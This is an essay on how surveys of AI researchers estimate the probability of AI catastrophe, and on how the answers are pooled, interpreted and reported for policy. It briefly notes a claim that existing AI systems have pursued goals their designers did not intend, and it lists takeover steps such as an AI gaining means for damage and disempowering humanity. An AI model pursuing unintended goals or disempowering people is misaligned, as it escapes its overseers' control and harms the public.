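Some survey respondents have said how unsure they are. In May 2021, 44 people who work on long-term risks from AI answered two survey questions about the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20 percent for this happening because of too little technical safety research, and 30 percent for it happening because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. Many respondents added that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, or that they might answer differently if they spent more time on the question.

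One respondent answered with ranges instead of single numbers, giving 10 to 50 percent for the first question and 10 to 90 percent for the second. We can fit these to the Beta model if we assume that each range covers the middle 80 percent of the person's curve. The range of 10 to 90 percent then matches a flat curve, with a precision of 2 and no evidence behind it. The range of 10 to 50 percent roughly fits a curve with a = 2 and b = 5, which has a precision of 7. That is almost the same as the median precision in the survival study, but it comes from only one person, who didn't say what the ranges meant.

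Some of the instability came from ambiguity in the question. One person answered 50 percent to the second question but added that on the most plausible narrow reading, their answer would be more like 15 percent. This person may have had fairly firm views about both readings. A survey that recorded only the 50 percent would make it look as if they were either very worried or had no idea.

These comments are limited evidence about AI researchers in general. Only about 38 percent of those invited took part, the comments were voluntary, and the questions covered more than extinction. Still, the respondents study the subject for a living, and many didn't trust their own numbers. Most ESPAI respondents have thought about it far less, so their beliefs are probably even less precise.

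### Limits on the average belief

If we assume how unsure respondents are, we can use the model to put limits on their average belief. In the 2022 ESPAI, the mean probability respondents gave for extremely bad outcomes was 14 percent. Of the respondents, 25 percent answered 0, 66 percent answered between 0 and 50, and 9 percent answered 50 or more.

To get a lower limit, suppose everyone in the top group wrote exactly 50 and meant "don't know", and all other answers are accurate. Replacing the top group's answers with the average of everyone else's lowers the mean from 14 to about 10.4 percent.

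The overall mean belief could be at most about 17.6 percent if all the high answers are sincere, everyone has a precision of at least 20, and people start out finding every probability equally plausible. The people who wrote 0 could then have a mean belief of up to 5 percent, which would add at most 1.25 points to the overall mean. The answers between 0 and 50 would rise by up to 3.6 points on average, which would add up to another 2.4 points.

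The limits depend on the assumptions. If precision could be as low as 7.2, the median in the survival study, the upper limit would be 24 percent. If people instead started from all possible divisions among five outcomes and had a precision of at least 20, it would be about 15.5 percent. With the sceptical start and eighteen cases' worth of evidence, the lower limit would fall to about 7 percent.

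A range of 7 to 24 percent describes what these researchers might believe on average more fairly than the single figure of 14 percent. Using the paired answers, or asking people directly how sure they are, could narrow the range, but it would still describe only the researchers' beliefs. The model adjusts their answers without adding any facts about AI, so if most of them are wrong about how hard advanced systems will be to control, the corrected average will be wrong too.

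## How should the answers be combined into one figure?

In 2023, the median answer to ESPAI's general extinction question was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Both figures summarise the same 1,321 answers, so they differ only because of the pooling rule, the formula that combines many people's probabilities into one. Other rules would give other figures, some possibly well below 5 percent.

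### Ten answers and five rules

Suppose ten researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50 percent. The median is 5 percent and the arithmetic mean is 10.2 percent. A trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme answers at both ends and averages the rest. Leaving out the lowest and highest answers gives 6.5 percent. Although this removes one answer from each end, it lowers the figure because the 50 makes up almost half of the total and the 0 adds nothing to it.

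The geometric mean of odds works with odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.25 and 50 percent to odds of 1. To pool n answers, we multiply their odds and take the nth root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds turns them back into a probability. In the geometric mean of odds, a step from 0.1 to 1 percent counts about as much as a step from 1 to 10 percent, whereas in the arithmetic mean the smaller step hardly counts. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasts, 1 and 10 percent. If the lower one falls to 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean drops only from 5.5 to 5.05 percent, but the geometric mean of odds drops from 3.2 to 1.0 percent.

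Extremizing raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50 percent. With a power of 2, a pooled forecast of 80 percent becomes 94 percent, and one of 20 percent becomes 6 percent. The usual justification is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. If ten people lean the same way for different reasons, the group has reason to be more confident than any one member.

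The two zeros among the ten answers make the geometric mean of the odds 0. An answer of 0 has odds of 0, and one such answer is enough to make the product 0. An answer of 100 percent has infinite odds, and if a sample contains both a 0 and a 100, the mean is undefined. Analysts therefore drop such answers or replace them with less extreme values, and the choice has a large effect.

| Treatment of the two zeros | Geometric mean of odds |
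|---|---|
| Drop them | 6.9% |
| Replace with 1% | 4.7% |
| Replace with 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Replace with 0.01% | 1.9% |
| Replace with 1 in a million | 0.8% |
| Leave as 0 | 0% |

None of these replacements would change the median, and the mean would stay between 10.2 and 10.4 percent. In the 2022 ESPAI, a quarter of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 0. Replacing those zeros with 1 in a million instead of 1 percent would make the pooled odds ten times lower. That difference would come from the analyst's choice of replacement, since the respondents wrote only "0".

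Extremizing makes the result even more sensitive. If we start from 4.7 percent, an exponent of 1.73 gives 0.55 percent and one of 2.5 gives 0.05 percent. The same ten answers can therefore produce a combined figure of 10 percent or 0.05 percent.

The method of combining answers also makes a large difference in real survey data. The XPT's public data contain 156 non-zero answers on extinction from AI by 2100. Converted into risk per year, they have a mean of 0.12 percent, a median of 0.013 percent and a geometric mean of odds of 0.0055 percent. The mean is about 22 times the geometric mean of odds, whereas the AI experts' median is eight times the superforecasters' median.

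### What the forecasting tournaments show

The best evidence for pooling odds comes from the Good Judgment Project. Mellers and colleagues report that, of the many rules the project tried, the most successful was a geometric mean of odds, extremized by an exponent estimated from the data. This rule outperformed the alternatives in all four years and beat the simple mean of a control group by as much as 60 percent.

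That 60 percent overstates the benefit of pooling odds, because the winning algorithm also gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people who had been accurate or had put in more effort. In a narrower test on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, the geometric mean of the odds, even without extremizing, still beat both the median and the arithmetic mean. Extremizing improved it further.

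The advantage was smaller when one analyst compared the rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122, a gain about twice as large as the original gap between the best and worst rules. Extremizing the weighted forecasts with an exponent of 2.5 left the Brier score almost unchanged but made the logarithmic score worse. Because the logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes most heavily, this result is a reason for caution about extremizing estimates of extinction risk.

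All of this evidence depends on questions whose answers eventually become known. The usual way of choosing an exponent does too, because it picks the one that would have worked best on past questions from the same group. Theorists have also derived an exponent of about 1.73 that gives the best guaranteed performance without past scores, but only under assumptions about how the forecasters' information overlaps. Nobody appears to have checked those assumptions for AI researchers, many of whom have read the same few arguments.

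The tournaments also provide little evidence about how to combine very small probabilities. When all the individual forecasts are between 10 and 90 percent, the arithmetic and geometric rules usually differ by no more than 3 percentage points. They diverge near 0, where many of the extinction estimates are. Learning which rule is better at pooling forecasts of 1 in 1,000 would take thousands of resolved questions.

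### Arguments that don't need a resolved question

A theoretical advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether we combine people's answers before or after accounting for new evidence, as long as they agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose two people put a risk at 1 and 50 percent, then see evidence that they agree should multiply the odds by four. Their probabilities rise to 3.9 and 80 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives 28.7 percent in either order. With the arithmetic mean, averaging the new answers gives 41.9 percent, but averaging the old ones and then applying the evidence gives 57.8 percent.

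The arithmetic mean has the advantage of preserving totals. ESPAI's respondents divide 100 percent among five outcomes, so the five means must total 100, whereas the 2023 medians total only 75. The geometric mean of odds can also fail to total 100 if we apply it to each outcome separately. If one person divides 100 percent among three outcomes as 80, 10 and 10, and another as 10, 80 and 10, the pooled figures are 40, 40 and 10, which total 90.

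The argument for using the median is that a few wild answers can't move it. In a survey the size of ESPAI, one of 1,321 answers can shift the mean by less than a tenth of a point. But a group of respondents who all misread the question, or who all write 50 for "don't know", can shift the mean a lot. The median's drawback is that it also ignores how high the sincere high answers are.

The mean is exactly right if one of the ten researchers has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that person, because the chance of catastrophe is then a tenth of the first answer, plus a tenth of the second, and so on. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who has heard 10 percent from one expert and 1 percent from another and doesn't know which to trust. It recommends the mean, which is 5.5 percent. The geometric rule gives 3.2 percent.

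Suppose, as a more extreme case, that one engineer thinks a bridge has a 50 percent chance of collapsing tonight and another puts the chance at one in a trillion. We should stay off the bridge unless we are almost certain that the first engineer is wrong. Yet the geometric mean of their odds is one in a million, which would make the bridge seem safe enough to drive across.

The choice between the two rules therefore depends on why respondents differ. If they have different evidence about the same thing, pooling the odds makes sense, and a very low answer may come from someone who knows something the others don't. If they hold rival theories of which at most one is true, the mean is better, though using it requires assuming that someone in the sample is right. The second case seems closer to AI risk, because the two sides in the XPT exchanged evidence for months and still disagreed by a factor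 of eight.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

The most ambitious attempt to get a different figure from people's answers is *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the contest entry for which 42 people estimated the probabilities of the steps leading to catastrophe. Its author, a health economist credited under the forum username Froolow and also as Alex Bates, adapted the steps from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to fit the contest's question about an out-of-control AI. The 42 were readers of three online forums, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

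| Step, assuming AI exists and the earlier steps have happened | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are at first much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
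| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six steps (product) | 18.7% |

These averages are geometric means of odds, calculated after answers of 0 and 100 percent were changed to 1 and 99, so an answer of 99.9 percent counted as more certain than an answer of 100. When asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2 percent, not far from the product.

The method draws one person's answer at random for each step and multiplies the answers together. It comes from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had applied it to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Of the author's 5,000 simulated products, about half were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 were 50 percent or higher. The geometric mean of odds across the simulations was 1.6 percent, less than a tenth of the original 18.7 percent.

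Many of the products are low because a high answer to one step can't offset a low answer to another. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth step at 100 percent doesn't raise the result. The author concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent, and that researchers should try to find out whether we do.

The 1.6 percent figure depends much more on the pooling rule than on the simulation. When the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so simulating them doesn't change the arithmetic mean. A reader pointed this out, and the author confirmed that multiplying the plain averages of the six steps gives 9.74 percent, close to the mean of 9.65 percent across the simulations. Using the geometric mean of odds instead of the arithmetic mean accounts for the whole drop from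 9.65 to 1.6 percent.

The 1.6 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the essay's own interpretation of the results. If there is a 5 percent chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50 percent, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

### Objections to the method, and the author's replies

Treating the respondents' disagreement as uncertainty about the risk is itself questionable. One reader compared two people who both answer 50 percent. The first is sure that the outcome depends on something like a coin toss. The second thinks the problem is either easy, with a 1 percent risk, or very hard, with a 99 percent risk, and can't tell which. The simulation would treat their answers as identical, although the beliefs behind them are completely different. The author accepted that the weakest premise was treating a survey of people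 interested in AI risk as a reliable distribution of the risk.

When we mix different people's answers, we also assume that someone who is worried about one step is no more likely than others to worry about the next. Another reader imagined two people who each estimate six steps, one giving every step 10 percent and the other 99 percent. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94 percent, with a mean of 47 percent. If we pick one of the two people at random for each step, the mean product is only 2.6 percent, because nearly every simulated chain includes at least one 10 percent answer.

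The author replied with a table of correlations between the steps, which were stronger than chance would produce, though most involved the step about how hard safe systems are to build. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers together, a more direct check, raised the geometric mean of odds from 1.6 to 2.3 percent and the arithmetic mean from about 9.6 to 17.3 percent. The author didn't consider this fatal to an argument about orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for the geometric mean, but mixing different people's answers had lowered the arithmetic mean by nearly half.

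A few low answers also greatly affect the combined figure. When the author removed extreme answers to each step at a reader's suggestion, the geometric mean rose to roughly 7 percent. The author said only a specialist could judge whether removing them was right.

Other critics objected to the chain of steps. Carlsmith's argument lists things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, so uncertainty about any of them produces many low probabilities when the steps are multiplied together. We could instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If each had a 60 percent chance, the chance of survival would be under 5 percent, and the same simulation would produce mostly high risks. The author agreed that the structure of the model needed a separate analysis.

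The most general objection is that for many decisions the spread of a belief doesn't matter. Suppose a safety programme costs c and prevents a loss of V if a catastrophe would otherwise have happened. With a known probability p, its expected net benefit is pV − c. If we are unsure of p and our second-order belief is g(p), we average over it:

∫ (pV − c) g(p) dp = V ∫ p g(p) dp − c

= V × (mean of g) − c

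If the benefit of a choice is a linear function of the probability of catastrophe, and the decision can't wait for more information, two people with the same mean estimate of that probability should make the same choice. This is true even if one is certain that the risk is 10 percent and the other thinks it is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent.

In reply, the author described a house that has either bad wiring, with a 50 percent chance of fire each year, or good wiring, with a 1 percent chance. No house has the average risk, and the owner should act differently in the two cases. Suppose one house in five has bad wiring, which makes the mean risk 10.8 percent, and that rewiring costs 5 percent of the house's value and prevents any fire. An owner who doesn't know which wiring the house has should rewire, because 5 percent is less than the expected loss of 10.8 percent. An owner who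 can find out first will rewire only if the wiring is bad, for an expected cost of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 percent. An inspection is therefore worth up to 3.2 percent of the house's value.

The author is right that the spread matters when we can learn more before acting, and this supports the essay's call for research into which kind of world we live in. But it doesn't support using 1.6 percent as the risk in the meantime. For the house, the geometric mean of odds is about 2.5 percent when weighted by how common each kind of wiring is. An owner who relied on that figure would decide that rewiring wasn't worth 5 percent, and would lose more than 10 percent on average. In the discussion, the author said that the preference for the geometric mean was weak and that the point about distributions was the one that mattered.

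### AI Impacts' second look at its own averages

AI Impacts also had to choose a rule for combining ESPAI's forecasts about timing. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and took the arithmetic mean of the curves' probabilities for each year. In December 2024, AI Impacts announced a reanalysis by Adamczewski, who tried other ways of combining the 2023 answers. The reanalysis covers only the timing questions, but the answers to these are skewed in much the same way as the answers about catastrophe.

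| Full automation of labour within | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

For early dates, a minority of respondents who give high probabilities pulls the mean above the median. For late dates, most respondents are nearly certain, and a sceptical minority pulls the mean below the median. With the arithmetic mean, the forecast probability of full automation of labour doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843. For some intermediate dates, such as 2100, the answers cluster near 0 and near 100 percent, so any average is a probability that few respondents gave.

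Adamczewski chose the median for the new headline forecast and also merged the questions about tasks and occupations. The result is a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. The earlier forecast for tasks alone reached those levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. The respondents and their answers were the same, so the move from 2047 to 2073 does not reflect a change of opinion, though most readers would take it for one. By contrast, changing the type of curve fitted to each person's answers made hardly any difference.

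The reasons for choosing the median were modest. It is convenient because pooling the probabilities for each year gives the same result as pooling the years for each probability. Adamczewski rated the median's effect on the numbers as high but the confidence that it was an improvement as "very low", and called the arithmetic mean a reasonable option.

The geometric mean of odds was unusable because, for almost every year, many respondents' curves were at 0 or 1. Rounding also biased the result toward high probabilities, because the computer can store a number extremely close to 0 but rounds one equally close to 1 up to exactly 1.

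Adamczewski also tried winsorizing, which means replacing every value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. The choice of limit then largely determined the result, as in the example of the ten researchers. The geometric mean of odds roughly matched the ordinary mean only when the limits were about 10 and 90 percent, so that every answer below 10 percent counted as 10 percent. Adamczewski considers such limits extreme, and they would be even more extreme for catastrophe, where most answers are below 10 percent.

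### Should confidence or focal answers change the figure?

Giving more weight to people with more precise beliefs is appealing. In the Beta model, if respondents learned from entirely separate cases, we could add their cases together. Apart from a small adjustment for the starting beliefs, the pooled belief is then a mean weighted by precision:

pooled mean = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Suppose one person has a mean belief of 2 percent with a precision of 90, and another has a mean belief of 30 percent with a precision of 10. The mean weighted by precision is 4.8 percent, whereas the plain mean is 16 percent.

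Such weights are justified only if respondents have separate evidence and good reason for their confidence, and neither condition seems to hold for AI risk. If researchers have read the same papers, we would count the same evidence many times. Confidence can also be misplaced, as with the people in the dementia study who said they had no chance of getting a common disease and called that answer exact. If we weighted AI researchers by stated confidence, those who are sure of 0 and those who are sure of disaster could dominate the result, regardless of what they know.

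The Good Judgment Project's weights avoided this problem because they came partly from past accuracy. We could likewise weight the XPT's participants by their scores on resolved questions. But those scores had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so the weights would probably change the pooled figure very little. Weighting by stated precision would be reasonable if confident respondents were more accurate on scored questions about AI, and if they were confident for different reasons.

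Corrections for focal answers are easier to justify when they rest on what the individual respondent has said. If a researcher answers 50 percent and then says they have no idea, that answer shouldn't count as an even chance of catastrophe. Removing it lowers the mean of the ten answers from 10.2 to 5.8 percent and leaves the median at 5 percent. Leaving out such respondents assumes that they would otherwise have answered like everyone else, so it works best when there are few of them.

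Zeros need different treatment. If a respondent who answered 0 chooses 1 in 10,000 when a follow-up question offers finer options, that number should replace the 0. This would barely affect the mean but would make it possible to calculate a geometric mean of odds. Respondents who insist on 0 should stay in the sample, because removing them would exclude the least worried people and raise the average. Removing both zeros from the ten answers would give a mean of 12.8 percent and a median of 7.5 percent.

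Corrections that depend only on a model shouldn't change the headline figure. The Beta correction can move a 5 percent answer up or down depending on the assumed starting belief, which no survey of AI researchers has measured. It can still be used to test how much a pooled figure might shift, and for the 2022 mean it gives a range of 7 to 24 percent. The arithmetic mean is the best starting point for decisions that depend on the expected loss, after removing the answers of 50 percent that respondents themselves have disavowed. The median is better for describing a typical researcher's answer, and it needs no such correction unless there are enough uninformative answers to shift it.

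## How should the estimates be collected and reported?

Choosing between a mean and a median matters only if the numbers are worth publishing, and some researchers think governments should ignore them. The dispute reached a wider public in autumn 2026. In September, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported growing interest in "p(doom)", a person's probability of AI catastrophe, after a warning from Anthropic. A month later, the economist Tim Harford mocked such estimates in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), suggesting that anyone with too many considerations to keep in mind could "just make up a number".

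### Should governments use these numbers?

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail against using such estimates to set policy. They object to governments restricting people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of AI models that anyone can download, on the basis of a number that nobody can justify to the people affected. They don't object to forecasting as research.

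An insurer can justify a probability by counting accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no set of similar events to count. Forecasters have tried comparisons with extinct animals and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can make up for missing records. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid by extrapolating from thousands of smaller impacts they have observed, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and their estimates vary widely. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent.

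Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records, which might otherwise show whose judgment to trust, can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and the two forecasters answer different questions. Reliably showing that the other forecaster is better, using the logarithmic score, would take around a hundred million forecasts.

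That number depends heavily on the set-up. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent, and the forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores differently. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1 percent, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Exaggeration of rare risks could therefore be detected with enough questions, but the XPT has far too few resolved ones, and skill at judging other rare events might not carry over to AI.

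Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. They accept that estimates could also be too low, but put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They praise the XPT for publishing its forecasters' reasons, but think policymakers should disregard surveys that only combine researchers' answers.

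Katja Grace responds to criticism of this kind in AI Impacts' FAQ. She argues that a government has to guess how large a technology's harms and benefits will be, whether it regulates the technology or rushes it. Without a trustworthy model, she says, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She adds that the survey disproved a claim people used to make, that nobody who worked in AI worried about extinction, which would have been a strong reason for reassurance if true.

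Grace's second argument is more secure because it holds even if respondents are bad at estimating probabilities, as long as many of them sincerely take the danger seriously. The first argument would need evidence that researchers guess better than officials do. Grace calls the answers rough estimates and thinks they are often a better reason for urgent analysis than for acting on the exact figures.

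The law professor Matthew Tokson answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He argues that their standard, under which the state may not act on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, would invalidate a large share of existing law. He also thinks the parts of an extinction scenario have precedents. AI already surpasses humans in narrow domains, existing systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. These precedents are good reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they don't establish a particular probability, because the estimate depends on which precedents a person counts.

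*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a technical product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities more modestly, recommending them as a complement to scenario planning. Stating probabilities also makes it possible to track who predicts AI progress well.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy advice includes a forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected that people who consider the risk impossible to estimate can't be confident in that forecast either.

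Narayanan and Kapoor have since kept their position on probabilities. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary, their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI risk estimates lack the kind of data that insurers base theirs on. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a paper on AI and jobs, cites their view that the most defensible policies are those that work whichever forecast is right. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. The three want to test how well AI can automate AI research, as an early warning, and to make society's resilience central to managing the risks.

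### When a respondent's uncertainty changes the decision

Someone who maximises expected value needs only the mean estimate if a policy's benefit is proportional to the probability of catastrophe and nobody can learn more before deciding. In other cases, the best action can differ between two surveys with the same mean.

Suppose every respondent in two surveys has a mean estimate of 10 percent for the risk of a catastrophe. In survey A, they are all sure the risk is 10 percent. In survey B, they all think there is a five-in-six chance that the risk is 2 percent and a one-in-six chance that it is 50 percent. The catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a safety programme that would certainly prevent it costs 12 units.

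| How the government decides | Survey A | Survey B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, deciding now | No programme | No programme |
| Lowest expected cost, with the option of a study | No programme | Study first |
| Extra weight on possible high risks | No programme | Programme |
| Best worst case | No programme | Programme |

The first row compares 12 units with an expected loss of 10. For the second, suppose a study costing 2 units would reveal the true risk. The study would be worthless in survey A, where there is nothing to learn. In survey B, the government would buy the programme only if the risk turned out to be 50 percent, for a total expected cost of 2 + (1/6 × 12) + (5/6 × 2), or about 5.7 units. The study helps only if the catastrophe can't happen while it is under way and its results can distinguish the two cases. The XPT's four months of argument changed few minds, so the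 study would have to produce new evidence.

The third row represents an aversion to unknown probabilities. Hudomiet and Willis cite experiments that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, in which most people preferred to draw from an urn with a known mix of coloured balls than from one with an unknown mix. Economists can represent this aversion by giving the worse possibilities extra weight. One simple way is to square each possible expected loss, average the squares and take the square root. For survey B this gives √(5/6 × 2² + 1/6 × 50²), or about 20.5, so the government would treat the risk like a known risk of 20.5 percent and pay for the programme. Squaring is only an illustration, and economists dispute whether such an aversion is rational.

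The last row requires only the range of possible risks. Under the "maximin" rule, a government picks the option whose worst case is least bad. In survey B, the worst case is an expected loss of 50 units without the programme and a cost of 12 units with it.

Maximin doesn't account for what the government would waste if the risk were low. Under an alternative rule, minimax regret, the government picks the option with the smallest largest regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in hindsight. This rule also favours the programme in survey B, where the largest regret is 38 units without the programme and 10 with it. But if the risk ranged from 2 to 15 percent, the largest regret would be 3 units without the programme and still 10 with it, so the government would reject the programme under minimax regret but buy it under maximin. Both rules use the ends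 of the range, which respondents are probably least able to judge.

Tokson recommends maximin for AI because the risk is uncertain. But he applies it only when a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, so someone still has to decide whether the risk is closer to 5 percent or to 1 in 30 million. Regulation can also have a disastrous worst case if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the danger.

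Some policies can be justified without an estimate. If the programme in the example also brought 11 units of other benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks, its net cost would be 1 unit and it would be worth funding even at a risk of 2 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise recommends investments that are useful across scenarios, and warns that waiting for experts to agree isn't viable. A long halt to AI development would be harder to justify this way because it would cost so much if the risk were small.

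### Better questions

Adding follow-up questions to answers of 0 and 50 is probably the easiest improvement. An AI survey could ask whether the number rests on reasons the respondent could give, is a rough impression or is a pure guess, rather than offering only "equally likely" and "just unsure", as the Health and Retirement Study did. It should ask everyone this question, because people who are guessing also choose other round numbers. People who answer 0 could then choose between "impossible" and several very small probabilities, a format that worked well in the swine flu study.

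Surveys could also ask for a range, as the dementia study did. Some people in that study gave ranges that excluded their own first answer, so surveys should let respondents revise that answer. Surveys also have to define the range, for example by asking how low or high a respondent's estimate might be after a month of studying the question. That would also show how much respondents expect to learn.

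Another method suits events that vary in size. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose that forecasters choose the cut-offs themselves. A survey might ask how high a death toll from AI by 2100 would have to be for the respondent to think it less than 1 percent likely to be reached, and then repeat the question for 0.1 percent. The answers would not depend on the death toll the organisers use to define a catastrophe.

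Respondents need more than the option to enter decimals when they estimate probabilities below 1 percent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest practice in simulated worlds and a logarithmic score, which gives forecasters an infinite penalty if something they called impossible happens. Neither has been tested as a way to improve estimates of AI risk. A simpler option is to ask respondents whether the risk is above 1 in 10, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and so on, and then ask for a number within the chosen band. Few answers in the XPT were zero, which suggests that informed people will give very small probabilities if the format allows it, though perhaps not accurately.

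A survey could randomly assign experts to four groups, with or without comparisons to known risks and with or without the "1 in X" format, to measure how much the comparisons change their answers and how much of that change comes from the format. With as many respondents as the 2023 ESPAI, each group would have about 675 people. Even if answers typically differed from the group's geometric mean by a factor of 30, a twofold difference between two groups would be more than three standard errors. The comparisons shouldn't include earlier estimates of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that published medians will anchor later forecasts. If that happens, agreement between surveys would be weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

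ESPAI already assigns question wordings at random, but it doesn't ask anyone the same question twice. If the organisers asked a random 270 respondents again two weeks later, they could estimate the correlation between the two answers to within about 0.08, assuming it is around 0.6. The second survey should come soon enough that news about AI is unlikely to have changed anyone's mind. Answers in household surveys are unstable, which is a good reason to try this. LEAP could do it easily because it already surveys the same people repeatedly.

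A question about risk should also state what respondents should assume about policy. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity is lower if we count our ability to divert it, but that this lower figure would be a bad reason to stop preparing. Similarly, two AI researchers could agree about the technology but give different estimates because only one expects governments to act.

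For policy, the change in risk matters more than its level. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would ask respondents for the chance of an event with and without a proposed measure, then subtract one from the other. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses such a difference in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. Respondents may find these differences even harder to judge than the overall risk, but governments need them to compare policies.

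### What a confidence question adds

The survey at the Harvard event in March 2026 used two of these ideas. It had respondents assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" and rate their confidence in their answer on a five-option scale from "pure guess" to "firm, unchangeable view" (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

Before the event, the median attendee put the risk in the 40 to 60 percent bracket, but only 17 percent of attendees were "very" or "completely" confident in their answers. Without the confidence question, a reader might take the median for a firm belief that disaster is as likely as not. Comparing each person's two answers could also separate people who guessed the middle bracket from those who believed it.

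Attendees answered again after about an hour of talk, moderated conversation and audience questions. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the confident share from 17 to 28 percent. People who had known little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for those who had known a great deal. This fits the idea behind second-order models that new information changes a belief more when the belief rests on little evidence.

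The newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on the five-point scale. They had learned mainly from one speaker, Nate Soares, who was presenting the case in his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and the moderator, Greg Kestin, also wrote the paper. They interpret the result as a greater sense of clarity, and acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. A persuasive talk can make people more confident without giving them a balanced view of the evidence. Surveys should therefore publish stated confidence beside the estimates but not weight the estimates by it.

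The audience was self-selected, and only 89 of about 180 attendees gave answers to both surveys that the researchers could match. The brackets are also crude. Because the analysis uses the middle of each bracket, a change from 6 to 19 percent would go unnoticed, while a change from 19 to 21 would count as a rise of 17.5 points. The lowest bracket covers all answers under 5 percent, which would have included about 42 percent of the answers to the five-outcome question in the 2023 ESPAI.

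### A model statement

Better questions will help future surveys, but journalists can already report the existing answers more accurately. The headline "experts see a 5 percent chance of extinction" could become:

> In October 2023, AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15 percent took part. They estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 5 percent. About 42 percent of respondents answered less than 5 percent, 20 percent answered at least 5 but less than 10, and 38 percent answered 10 or more. At most 36 percent answered 0, compared with a quarter in 2022. On three differently worded questions about extinction or a similar permanent loss of human power, the median answers were 5, 5 and 10 percent, and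 between 41 and 51 percent of respondents answered 10 or more. These are researchers' opinions, which nobody can yet check against events.

The exact share of zeros in 2023 should replace the upper limit once someone has counted the zeros in the anonymised responses. Each part of the statement prevents a particular mistake.

| Part of the statement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Who received the invitation, and the response rate | Thinking that the figure represents all experts on AI |
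| "If machines one day do every task" | Thinking that respondents had to judge whether such machines will ever exist |
| "Extremely bad", with extinction as an example | Thinking that the 5 percent refers only to extinction |
| Shares below 5 percent and at 10 or more | Thinking that researchers agree on about 5 percent |
| Share at 0 | Thinking that every researcher sees some risk |
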